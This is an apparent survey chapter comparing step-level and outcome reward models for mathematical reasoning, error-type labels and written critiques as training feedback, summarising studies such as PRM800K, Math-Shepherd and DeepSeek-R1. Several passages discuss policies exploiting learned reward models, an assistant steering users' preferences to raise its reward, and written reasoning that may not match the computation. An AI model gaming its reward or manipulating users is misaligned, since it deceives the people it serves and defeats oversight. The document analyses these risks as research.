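GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The step reward model's selection had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The step reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions that a reward model mistakenly scores highly, and on the easiest fifth of the problems the outcome reward model did slightly worse as the pool grew, while the step reward model did not.

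The comparison is uneven, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. They trained the outcome reward model on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, more than ten times as many as they used for the step reward model. For the step reward model, they picked solutions that were hard to judge, about 86% of them wrong. The labels also differed in quality, because people read the steps, whereas a program assigned the outcome labels by comparing final answers and so approved solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The 6-point gap could come from labels that locate the errors, from the choice of solutions or from more accurate labels.

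The same two models also chose among 100 solutions to each of 234 exam questions published after GPT-4's pretraining data was collected. The step reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The step reward model's lead therefore can't be due to memorized test problems, though it could still be due to the uneven training data. The lead was smaller on the 84 competition questions (53.2% against 49.1%) than on the advanced high-school exams in calculus, chemistry and physics.

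### A large reward model in place of the labelers

Separating the possible causes took far more labels than people could supply. The researchers therefore used their large step reward model as the labeler for much smaller models, which had received about 200 times less pretraining computation. They labeled the same solutions, up to 200 per problem, in three ways:

| Source of the label | Can reject a right answer with faulty reasoning | Locates the first error |
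|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the final answer | No | No |
| Large reward model, one verdict per solution | Yes | No |
| Large reward model, one verdict per step | Yes | Yes |

Step labels produced the best reward model at every dataset size. With 200 solutions per problem, the large model's labels for whole solutions also worked noticeably better than final-answer checks. Locating errors and judging solutions accurately therefore both helped. Lightman and colleagues attribute the benefit of locating errors to credit assignment. Credit assignment is especially difficult on hard problems, where most solutions fail and the label "wrong" adds little information.

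Using a large model instead of human labelers weakens the experiment. The model labeled a solution wrong if any step had more than a 20% chance of being negative, so its label for the whole solution came from its step scores. A small model trained on step labels could copy those intermediate results directly, whereas people's judgments are probably less regular and harder to copy. The experiment is still better evidence for the value of locating errors than Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment, because it concerns reasoning and keeps the solutions and the judge the same.

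The choice of solutions to label also mattered. In another small-scale test, a reward model trained on one solution per problem scored 1,000 more solutions to each problem. The researchers then labeled a selection of these, 80% of them high-scoring solutions with wrong final answers, which must contain mistakes the reward model had missed. They estimated that this was 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling solutions chosen at random. The estimate compares the slopes of fitted lines, and the result for the largest selected dataset fell slightly below its line. Outcome and step feedback can thus work together, since a free check of the final answer helps identify the solutions for which expensive step labels are most useful.

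### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The year before, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind had compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) and found little difference in final accuracy. They tested a model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and a vote or a reward model selected one. The team measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among right answers, how often the reasoning contained a mistake. People checked the reasoning in 200 solutions per model.

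| Training of the policy | Method of selection | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
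| Imitation of human-written solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two policies are about a point apart on final answers, but among solutions with correct final answers, those from the policy trained on final answers alone contain reasoning errors nearly twice as often. One problem it solved asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2. Because the final answer of 12 is correct, accuracy on final answers counts this solution as a success and can't reveal the difference between the two policies.

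However, the comparison between those two policies isn't a comparison of step labels with outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues count imitation of complete human-written solutions as process-based feedback, although it resembles training on corrections more than marking errors. The last two rows do compare the labels, and they differ by about nine of the 1,319 test problems and two of the 200 checked solutions. The raters disagreed by more than that. With the outcome reward model, the rate of faulty reasoning is 0.6% if a mistake counts only when both raters found it, and 8.3% if one rater is enough.

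Outcome labels seem to have done so well because the outcome reward model learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. When they used this reward model to train a policy that had never seen human-written solutions, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. A later theorem identifies conditions under which outcome feedback is not much harder to learn from than step feedback.

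Lightman and colleagues attribute the conflict between the two studies to scale. The DeepMind team had step labels for 1,560 solutions, whereas its outcome reward model learned from about 683,000 solutions, 96 for each of 7,118 problems. In OpenAI's small-scale data, a little step feedback also performs about as well as a lot of outcome feedback. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the DeepMind step reward model started from the parameters of the outcome reward model and so learned from both kinds of label. The problems also differed, since GSM8K solutions have fewer steps than MATH solutions, which leaves less to gain from locating an error.

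### Step labels without people

Later researchers mostly tried to avoid the cost of human labels. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a model continue each partial solution eight times. They counted its last step as good if at least one continuation reached the known answer. In the fraction problem, continuations from $5x = 6x-7$ would normally give the wrong answer, 7, so step 3 would count as bad.

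They also trained policies on the scores, which Lightman and colleagues had not done. Mistral 7B, a small open model, solved 28.6% of MATH problems before this training, 31.3% after reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model, and 33.0% after reinforcement learning with rewards at each step. On GSM8K the figures were 77.9%, 81.8% and 84.1%. Step rewards therefore helped in training a policy as well as in selecting solutions, although the outcome rewards here came from a learned model and not from an exact check of the answer.

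Continuing a solution from every step takes a lot of computation. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a binary search instead. They first test the midpoint of a wrong solution by continuing from it. If any continuation succeeds, the first error must come later. Otherwise, it probably comes earlier. A 64-step solution then needs about 6 tests rather than 64. The Google team collected 1.5 million step labels this way, nearly twice as many as PRM800K contains.

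These labels measure whether a step can still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A model continuing from $5x = 6x-7$ might notice the slip and fix it, and the false step would then count as good. A correct step on a hard problem might count as bad because the model fails eight times in a row. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that counting false steps as good is a bigger problem with models that routinely revise their own work. The first error is also a less natural place to stop labelling with such models, since a later step may repair it.

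Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much this substitution hurts performance. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on labels from three sources and tested each version on two tasks. The first task was to find the first error in a solution or accept the solution as sound. It was scored by F1, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on sound ones. The second task was to choose among eight solutions.

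| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Right final answers when choosing among 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Success of continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels were clearly the best for finding errors, with less than a third of the data, but marginally the worst for choosing answers. A plain majority vote beat all three at choosing answers, with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The answer-choosing test checks only final answers, so marking such a solution down earns a reward model no credit and may lower its score. Among 521 such solutions, the model trained on PRM800K found the first error in about a third, while one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s automatic labels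 found it in about 4%. Lightman and colleagues' main test also checked only final answers, so it may have understated the value of their labels.

Human labels soon lost their advantage. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the continuations and the language-model judge agreed on the first error, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on such data reached an F1 score of 73.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that they only instructed to look for errors, scored 87.9.

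### Training on final answers alone

While these methods were improving, developers made large gains by training models with automatic checks of final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this training raised the accuracy of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The model also learned to recheck and revise its reasoning, although none of its rewards were for individual steps.

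DeepSeek had tried step reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a policy learns to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this complicates the rest of training. The company found the models useful for ranking finished answers, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation. DeepSeek's experience shows that large gains are possible without step feedback, but the company published no numbers from its attempts, so step feedback might still have added to those gains.

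Final-answer rewards do not work for proofs, which have no short answer to check, and DeepSeek's later work returned to judging the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score whole proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. Because the verifier could predict the right score while listing flaws that did not exist, experts also graded its analyses, and the team trained a second model on those grades. They then trained the policy on the verifier's scores. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced the experts. With heavy computation at test time, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. The policy got one score per proof, as in outcome feedback, but the score depended on whether the steps were valid. Feedback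 can therefore reflect the reasoning without a separate reward for each step.

In 2026, researchers still consider step reward models important for choosing among samples, but step rewards have only a secondary role in training policies. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) observes that recent work on checkable problems rewards the final answer almost exclusively. It treats the effect of step rewards as an open question. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the challenge as adding step rewards without losing the reliability of a final-answer check, since a learned reward model can be biased and a policy can exploit it.

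Other recent methods try to obtain step feedback from outcome labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from these labels and keeps updating its reward model on the policy's latest answers. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model labels every step of a solution and then predicts whether the outcome is correct. It earns a reward only for the outcome prediction, yet it gets better at checking steps, much as Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model did.

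Locating the first error has brought only small gains in preference training. Step-DPO trains a model to prefer a correct step over the first wrong step in a solution, given the same correct steps before it. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) tested this method on seven open models. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.4 points on MATH and changed by −0.1 to +1.2 points on GSM8K. Some of these models already solved more than 90% of GSM8K, but there was plenty of room for improvement on MATH.

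### Rewarding reasoning that people endorse

Lightman and colleagues also favor step feedback for safety reasons. Outcome feedback rewards any method that produces a good result, including methods that people would reject if they understood them. Step feedback rewards a model for following reasoning that people have approved, which should also keep the reasoning readable. However, the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer.

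Uesato and colleagues make a related argument about actions. An assistant trained to maximize its users' total satisfaction over many conversations could raise its reward by steering them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own, a later change in their preferences doesn't alter the reward for the action that caused it, so training neither encourages nor prevents the manipulation. This approach also depends on people understanding what they are judging. An engineer can easily measure a computer chip's power consumption, but needs expert knowledge to evaluate each decision in its layout.

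Safer methods often make a model less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues describe the tax for step feedback as negative because their step reward model also led to more solved problems, and they hoped this would encourage developers to adopt step feedback. DeepSeek's experience weakens that hope for tasks where a program can check the final answer. On those tasks, a developer who wants human-approved reasoning may have to accept extra computation and a reward that the policy can exploit.

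## Naming the kind of error in a reasoning step

In the fraction problem, a step label shows that $5x = 6x-7$ is wrong, but not whether the model multiplied incorrectly, misread the problem or chose a bad method. A labeler could name the kind of error in a word or two. This error label doesn't contain the correction, so it is useful only if something else uses it. It could inform a reward model's score, determine what help a model gets during training, or serve as a hint when a model retries the question.

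Researchers have tried all three, but without error types that people assigned from scratch. In the first two cases, a language model chose the types. In the third, a language model planted errors of known types and people checked them. Joshi and colleagues did use types assigned by people, and removing them made no measurable difference.

### Asking about errors before scoring the step

An ordinary step reward model takes the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, and returns one score. That score combines whether the step contains an error with whether it is a good move toward the solution. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) separates these two judgments in PathFinder-PRM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

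The model processes each step twice. On the first pass, it fills two blanks after the text with a plus or a minus, one for mathematical errors and one for consistency errors. A mathematical error is a fault within the step, such as bad arithmetic or a misused formula. A consistency error is a conflict with the problem or with earlier steps. The model fills both blanks at once, so neither label can influence the other. On the second pass, the input is the same text with the two labels included, and the model fills a third blank for correctness. A correct step is free of errors and also a good way forward. The probability of a plus in this blank is the step's reward.

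Here are some possible steps in the fraction problem, with invented scores:

| Step | Mathematical | Consistency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The denominator is $3x-7$ | + | + | 0.97 |
| The denominator is $3x+7$ | + | − | 0.08 |
| From $x/(3x-7)=2/5$ we get $5x=6x-7$ | − | + | 0.05 |
| Note that $2/5 = 0.4$ | + | + | 0.30 |

The last step is true but doesn't help, which is why the reward can be low even when both error labels are positive.

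Most of the training data came from PRM800K. Pala and colleagues gave a plus in all three blanks to each step that its human labelers had marked positive. They gave neutral steps a minus for correctness and a plus in the other two blanks. To find the kind of error in each negative step, they had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, grade the step. They dropped the example if the model found no fault. They added about 55,000 solutions from a dataset with automatic step labels to the 345,000 from PRM800K, and used the same model to assign the error types.

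People decided that a step was wrong, and a model decided what type of error it was. The filter catches cases where the grader misses an error, but not cases where it picks the wrong type. The grading instructions also don't fit the definition of correctness well. They had the grader count each error under a single criterion where possible, and the third criterion covered only whether the step was clear and efficient. A miscalculated step could therefore fail on mathematics and still get a plus in the third blank, and the paper doesn't describe any correction for this.

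To find out what the error types contributed, the researchers trained two simpler versions. One predicted a single general error label before scoring, and the other predicted the score directly.

| Version | PRMBench | ProcessBench | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two error types, then the score | 67.7 | 69.5 | 48.3 |
| One general error label, then the score | 67.3 | 67.0 | 45.4 |
| Score only | 64.9 | 67.6 | 45.5 |

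PRMBench tests whether a model notices subtle faults, using about 83,000 labeled steps. The score rose by 2.8 points when the model looked for errors first and named their types, and by 2.4 points when it did so without naming types. On this test, most of the benefit came from treating error detection as a separate task, and naming the error added little. On steps that contradict earlier ones, the model with a dedicated consistency label scored lower (68.7) than the model without one (70.0).

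The other two tests are more favorable to error types. Zhang and colleagues also used ProcessBench, the task of finding the first error, and a general error label did slightly worse there than no label. The study's best evidence that the types themselves help is that removing them lowered the score on all four ProcessBench problem sets, by 1.5 to 3.6 points.

In guided search, a separate model proposes eight candidates for each next step and the reward model picks one. The last column gives the average share of problems solved on six mathematics tests. Nearly all of the gap of almost 3 points between the first two rows comes from the two smallest tests, where the version with error types solved two more of 30 problems on one and four more of 40 on the other. On the other four tests, the two versions are level on average. Pala and colleagues nevertheless describe the gap as a jump in real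 problem-solving performance. A plain majority vote over eight solutions scored 48.0, almost the same as the best guided search.

The gains are even smaller for a version trained on PRM800K alone. Predicting the error types first raised its ProcessBench score from 64.9 to 65.2 and its PRMBench score from 64.4 to 65.0. An earlier model trained on PRM800K had scored 58.5 on ProcessBench, so nearly all of PathFinder's lead over it must come from something else, such as more examples or a different training method. The paper gives one score per version and doesn't report how much scores would vary across repeated training runs.

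### Different help for different errors

Pala and colleagues used their scores only to judge and select steps, whereas *Reason, Reward, Refine* uses error types while training policies. Its four policies are small models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters, and their task is to solve physics problems at the level of Indian engineering entrance exams.

Each model first learns to imitate 2,494 worked solutions with numbered steps. It then attempts a problem, and GPT-4o compares the attempt with the reference solution and returns the number of the first wrong step, the error type and an explanation. The type determines what happens next:

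| Error type | Help given |
|---|---|
| The model misread the problem | An instruction to reread it and correct the misunderstanding |
| It applied the wrong law or concept | The relevant law, retrieved from a formula sheet |
| It miscalculated | The result of a short program that does the calculation |

With this help the model writes a second solution, which GPT-4o also checks. If the first error is in step $e$ of $n$ steps, the reward is

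$$r = \frac{e}{n+1},$$

and a solution with no error gets 1.

Suppose the problem asks how much heat raises the temperature of 67.2 liters of helium by 20 °C in a sealed cylinder, starting at standard temperature and pressure. A model might write:

1. The cylinder holds 3 moles.
2. Helium is monatomic, so its heat capacity at constant volume is $C_v = 1.5R$ per mole.
3. The heat is $3 \times 1.5 \times 8.31 \times 20$.
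4. The first three numbers multiply to 37.4.
5. Multiplying by 20 gives 374 joules.

The answer is 748, so only the last step is wrong and the reward is 5/6, or 0.83. If the model had used the wrong heat capacity in step 2, the reward would have been 2/6, or 0.33.

The formula rewards a model for getting further before it fails, but it also rewards splitting up the early steps. If the model had divided step 1 into three, the mistake about heat capacity would be in step 4 of 7, and the reward would rise to 0.5 with no improvement in the physics. The training procedure also skips any first attempt with a reward above 0.9, on the assumption that it is correct. A ten-step solution whose only mistake is in the last step gets 10/11, or 0.91, so it would be skipped despite the mistake.

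The reward depends on where the error is, but it is a single number that multiplies the log-probability of the whole second solution, so the update treats the steps before and after the error the same. The location therefore doesn't help with credit assignment the way Wu and colleagues' sentence-level rewards do.

The reward also relies on GPT-4o finding the right step. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models often misplace the first error in a student's solution. They tended to place misunderstandings of the question much too late, and missing or extra variables slightly too early. If GPT-4o does the same with physics, the reward for misreadings will be too high. A misreading in step 1 of 5 should get a reward of 0.17, but if GPT-4o places it in step 4, the reward is 0.67.

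### What the physics results can and can't show

These are the average accuracies on five sets of physics questions:

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi 3.5 Mini 3.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.5% | 46.1% | 44.8% | 50.5% |
| Formula sheet in the prompt | 41.1% | 53.3% | 51.2% | 54.3% |
| Imitation | 37.5% | 41.0% | 44.0% | 51.0% |
| DPO | 37.5% | 40.7% | 44.1% | 52.1% |
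| Error-routed training | 53.9% | 58.5% | 64.4% | 61.5% |

Error-routed training beat DPO by 9 to 20 points. Its lead over the strongest baseline in this table, the formula sheet, which needs no training, was 5 to 13 points, but the figure in the abstract is 10 to 16%.

Many other studies lack a comparison with binary feedback, and the one with DPO here was weak. To produce each rejected answer, the researchers had a language model insert one mistake into a correct solution, rather than using the policy's own mistakes. Both answers in a pair shared the same analysis of the problem and choice of physical principle, so the pairs couldn't teach a model to read more carefully or choose a better principle. DPO also made only one pass through the data, while error-routed training made 60. DPO changed average accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.1 points compared with imitation alone, an effect so small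 that it is hard to say what preference pairs could have achieved here.

The error-routed models also had much more information during training. GPT-4o saw the reference solution when it wrote its explanations, and the help could contain the answer. For the helium mistake, for example, the program would return 748 joules. The policy didn't get this help during testing, so it must have learned something that carried over to new problems. But it may have learned this from the explanations, the retrieved laws, the calculated results or the many extra rounds of practice.

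*Reason, Reward, Refine* doesn't include the obvious controls, which would repeat the training with the same help for every error or with help chosen at random. The researchers acknowledge in the limitations section that they didn't test the three kinds of help separately. They also trained each model only once.

Some evidence about types comes from the mistakes that remained. Conceptual errors were the most persistent. After training they appeared in 43% to 69% of the wrong answers on one of the five sets, PhysicsQA, and for two models this share was higher than before. A share of wrong answers can rise simply because other mistakes have become rarer, so it is more informative to multiply it by the model's error rate:

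| Model | Conceptual errors, share of wrong answers | Conceptual errors, share of all questions | Calculation errors, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 38.6% → 66.1% | 27% → 33% | 36% → 16% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.7% → 68.7% | 71% → 42% | 43% → 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8% → 42.7% | 53% → 23% | 27% → 21% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini 3.8B | 50.8% → 56.7% | 34% → 27% | 38% → 11% |

The arrows show the change from prompting only to error-routed training. The last two columns are rough estimates because the researchers classified only the solutions that followed the required format. By these estimates, calculation errors became rarer in all four models, and conceptual errors became rarer in three but more common in Qwen. Phi's errors became rarer even where their share rose.

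The difference may arise because a model can copy the result of a calculation into its solution but has to work out how to apply a retrieved law. It is unclear who classified these errors. According to the main text, four human evaluators did, with kappas of 0.75 to 0.89, but the appendix describes a language model that looked for each type of error in turn.

### Telling a model what kind of mistake it is reading

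A more direct test is to show a model a faulty reasoning chain and vary what it is told about the error. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about images. For each question, GPT-5 had written a reasoning chain with exactly one error, of one of four types: misperceiving the image, misunderstanding the question, misapplying outside knowledge, or reasoning badly from correct facts.

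The researchers drew 200 random examples and asked five models to answer the original questions, without training them. In the last two rows, the model saw the faulty chain with either the step containing the error marked or the error type named, but not both.

| What the model saw | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
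| Question only | 81.0% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 78.5% | 73.0% |
| With the faulty chain | 82.5% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Wrong step marked | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 82.5% | 75.5% |
| Error type named | 90.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 84.5% | 76.5% |

Marking the step raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 points over the chain alone. Naming the type of error raised it by 7 to 9 points for the three strongest models, but by only 4.5 and 2.5 points for the other two. Gemini's wrong answers fell from 35 to 19, and Llama's from 52 to 47. Compared with marking the step, naming the type led the stronger models to answer 11 to 15 more questions correctly. The weaker models answered only 4 and 2 more correctly, differences that could easily be chance.

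This is the clearest evidence that a type can be more useful than a location. The amount of information doesn't seem to explain the difference, since a choice among four types and a choice among a handful of steps both carry about 2 bits at most. The chains averaged only 95 words, so a strong model told that something was wrong could probably find the step by itself. Knowing the type also helps the model decide what to do next. A model told that the error is one of perception can look at the image again, whereas a marked step may look reasonable to a model that misperceives the image in the same way. A weaker model may look again and still make the same mistake.

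*Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Putting GPT-4's error types in the prompt helped large models correct mathematical mistakes but did little for open models such as Llama 2.

The labels in Shi and colleagues' test were unusually clean. GPT-5 inserted each error to fit a given type, and 20 subject experts then reviewed 10,000 chains. They removed any chain that was incoherent, had the wrong label or could plausibly belong to more than one type. After the first round 3,929 chains remained, and 1,997 were left at the end. Models' own mistakes are unlikely to fit the types so neatly, and a single chain may contain several mistakes.

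A person or model also has to identify the type of error. When told that a chain contained an error, Gemini chose the right type 66.65% of the time, the best result among 12 models. Human experts scored between 76% and 90%. If the four types were equally common and wrong choices were spread evenly among the other three, a label from Gemini would provide about 0.55 bits of information out of a possible 2, and a label from the best experts would provide about 1.35.

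The models that would benefit most from error types may also be the least able to name them correctly. Gemini answered 85.5% of the original questions correctly in a sample where it had named the error type correctly, and 74.5% in a sample where it had not. The gap was larger for GPT-5.2 (87.0% against 71.5%). Differences in question difficulty may explain part of these gaps, but naming an error also seems to use much of the knowledge needed to answer the question. Error types should therefore be most useful when they come from a source that already has the answer, such as a human expert or a verifier with the reference solution.

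### One mistake, two labels

*Reason, Reward, Refine* includes a problem in which a rigid diatomic gas does 10 joules of work while expanding at constant pressure, and the model has to find the heat absorbed. The ratio of heat to work is $C_p/R$, where $C_p$ is the heat capacity at constant pressure. This ratio is 7/2 for a rigid diatomic gas, so the answer is 35 joules. The faulty solution uses 5/2, the value for a monatomic gas, and gets 25 joules.

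The paper classifies this as a conceptual error because the solution uses the wrong formula. But the model may have overlooked the word "diatomic", which would make it a misreading. The written step looks the same either way. An instruction to reread the problem could fix a misreading, but it wouldn't help if the model has learned that diatomic gases have a heat capacity of $5R/2$. The verifier is supposed to consider misreadings first, then conceptual errors, then calculation errors. This order can make labels more uniform, but it can't show which explanation is true. A written comment that the gas is diatomic and that its ratio is therefore 7/2 would correct either error.

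The line $5x = 6x-7$ is just as ambiguous under Pala and colleagues' two error types. It is a mathematical error because the multiplication is wrong, and a consistency error because the new equation contradicts the previous one.

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the errors in failed solutions, so they could measure how training changes a model's mistakes. They tried label sets of different sizes. With large sets, the labels often changed from one run to the next, and human experts who reviewed the changes found that the alternatives were often equally valid. The researchers settled on four types of error: factual, mathematical, logical and executional (mistakes in turning a derivation into code).

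Four types still overlapped. The paper gives the example of a model that has $y = A/x$ and concludes that $x = Ay$, when it should be $x = A/y$. This is a mathematical error if the model did the algebra wrong, and a logical error if it drew a conclusion that doesn't follow.

To see how much the choice of labeler mattered, Woodward and colleagues had two language models classify the errors in the same 52 failed solutions:

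| Error type | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 83 | 80 |
| Logical | 32 | 26 |
| Executional | 36 | 23 |
| Factual | 16 | 26 |

They consider this agreement satisfactory for overall statistics but acknowledge that the labels for individual problems are noisy. The overall figures also deserve some caution, because Claude found 0.31 factual errors per failed solution and gpt-oss found 0.50. That gap of 0.19 is almost as large as the study's main effect, a fall from 0.59 to 0.37 factual errors per failed solution after reinforcement learning. Since gpt-oss classified the errors both before and after training, the fall may well be real, but its size could depend on which errors the labeler counts as factual.

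Mistakes in individual labels are a bigger problem for training than for statistics. In a survey of errors, one mislabeled step may cancel out another, but when the labeled error type determines what help the model gets on a problem, a wrong label leads to the wrong kind of help.

### How many types should there be?

People also disagree when the list of types is long. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two annotators independently checked records of AI agents at work for 17 kinds of error. Raw agreement is misleading here because most kinds of error are absent from most records, so two annotators who rarely mark anything will agree nearly all the time. The positive F1 score avoids this by counting only the errors that at least one of them marked. It averaged 0.548 between the two annotators, which would mean they agreed on about 11 errors if each had marked 20. GPT-5.6's agreement with the annotators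 was slightly higher, at 0.608, so low agreement isn't unique to machine labelers.

Shorter lists of error types also leave some disagreement. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) sorted errors into seven categories and compared the consensus of two human experts with the labels of two language models. The three sets of labels matched on 68.2% of the errors. The paper gives misapplied domain knowledge as an example of an ambiguous case, since it could count as a conceptual error or a reasoning error.

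*ArabiGEE* (2026), a study of Arabic grammar rather than reasoning, shows the effect of detail on agreement more directly, because the same annotators used a taxonomy with several levels. The F1 score for agreement between two annotators was 79 to 89 for the broader error types and 69 to 76 for the finest labels.

The form of the question matters as well as the number of labels. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025) treated each of six categories as a separate yes-or-no decision, so an annotator could record two causes for one failure instead of having to choose between them. The average kappa was 0.88, but the two annotators had co-written the paper and presumably knew the definitions well, which makes high agreement easier. Joshi and colleagues' tick boxes also allowed more than one label, while *Reason, Reward, Refine* needs a single type to decide which help to give.

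Detailed types can be useful even if the individual labels are uncertain. Yoshida and colleagues examined 583 wrong solutions by Llama 3.3 70B to competition problems and sorted the errors by hand into 21 classes, with some solutions in several classes. The most common was applying a theorem without meeting its conditions, with 77 cases. They turned eight of the classes into five questions for the model to consider as it worked, such as whether it had used all the conditions in the problem. They then compared this prompt with simpler ones on 4,300 problems from the same collection, including many of those they had analyzed. The table shows the average number of wrong answers over ten runs:

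| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,111 | 692 | 2,058 |
| "Pay particular attention" | 1,105 | 596 | 2,068 |
| Two broad error types | 1,102 | 474 | 2,067 |
| Eight detailed error types | 1,079 | 443 | 2,022 |

The detailed prompt did best for all three models, including two whose mistakes the researchers hadn't studied, but it beat the broad prompt by only 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. The gain may not come from the finer classification, because the detailed prompt was also longer and more concrete, and the researchers had chosen its wording by testing versions on Llama.

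A few labeling mistakes do little harm when error types are used this way, because the prompt depends only on which errors are common. If an annotator puts a few solutions in a similar class, the prompt's five questions stay the same. A reward model trained on the same 21 classes would learn from each individual label, including the wrong ones. It would also have few examples of the rarer classes, three of which contained five cases or fewer.

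## Written critiques compared with the message "correct" or "incorrect"

Unlike a label from a fixed list of error types, a written critique can also suggest what to try next. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the written descriptions did not visibly harm the trained model, but that model only imitated text about other models' mistakes. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) used critiques in reinforcement learning, where the model receives them on its own answers.

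The critiques are available only during training. People who use the finished model want a good answer the first time, so the model has to learn what the critiques contain.

The learner was Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, wrote the critiques. It received the problem and the attempted solution but no answer key, and was instructed to give concrete hints in under 200 words, ending with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The learner then received its own attempt and the critique, and wrote a new solution that mentioned neither.

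A model rewarded for both its first attempt and its attempt after a critique can learn to follow critiques without getting better at answering unaided. On Knights and Knaves, a type of logic puzzle, this training brought accuracy after a critique to 63.6%, but first attempts reached only 35.2%. A model trained without critiques got 37.3%.

### Learning from revisions and predicting critiques

Song and colleagues propose two remedies. One, which they call self-distillation, trains the model's first attempt to resemble the attempt it makes after a critique:

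1. The model writes $N$ first attempts from the question $x_0$ alone ($N$ was 8).
2. The larger model writes a critique of each attempt.
3. The learner revises each attempt, which gives the revisions $y_1^1,\dots,y_1^N$.
4. A program scores every first attempt and every revision as right (1) or wrong (0).
5. The policy moves in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_1^i-\bar r_0\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1^i\mid x_0),$$

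where $r_1^i$ is the reward of revision $i$ and $\bar r_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts.

The last factor contains the question but not the critique. Suppose the model answers that the Genie's actor is alive, a critique points out that Williams died in 2014, and the revised answer is correct. The update makes the model more likely to give the revised answer when it sees only the question.

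The model wrote the revision in response to a longer prompt than the one in the formula, so an exact update would multiply each term by the ratio of the revision's probabilities under the two prompts. On AIME 2024 problems, the logarithm of this ratio had an average absolute value of about 142, which corresponds to a factor of roughly $10^{62}$, too extreme for training. Song and colleagues leave out this correction factor, which makes the update biased. In their tests, this was more stable than keeping the factor and capping its size.

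Scheurer, Campos and colleagues had used a simpler version in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). Their model revised its text in response to human-written feedback, then learned to imitate the good revisions. Song and colleagues found that training a model to imitate only the correct revisions worked less well than their own method, which also uses the failures.

The other remedy is critique prediction. The model gets the question and its own attempt, and learns to write the critique $c$ that the larger model wrote. The training objective rewards both attempts as before and adds the loss

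$$-\log \pi_\theta(c\mid x_0,y_0)$$

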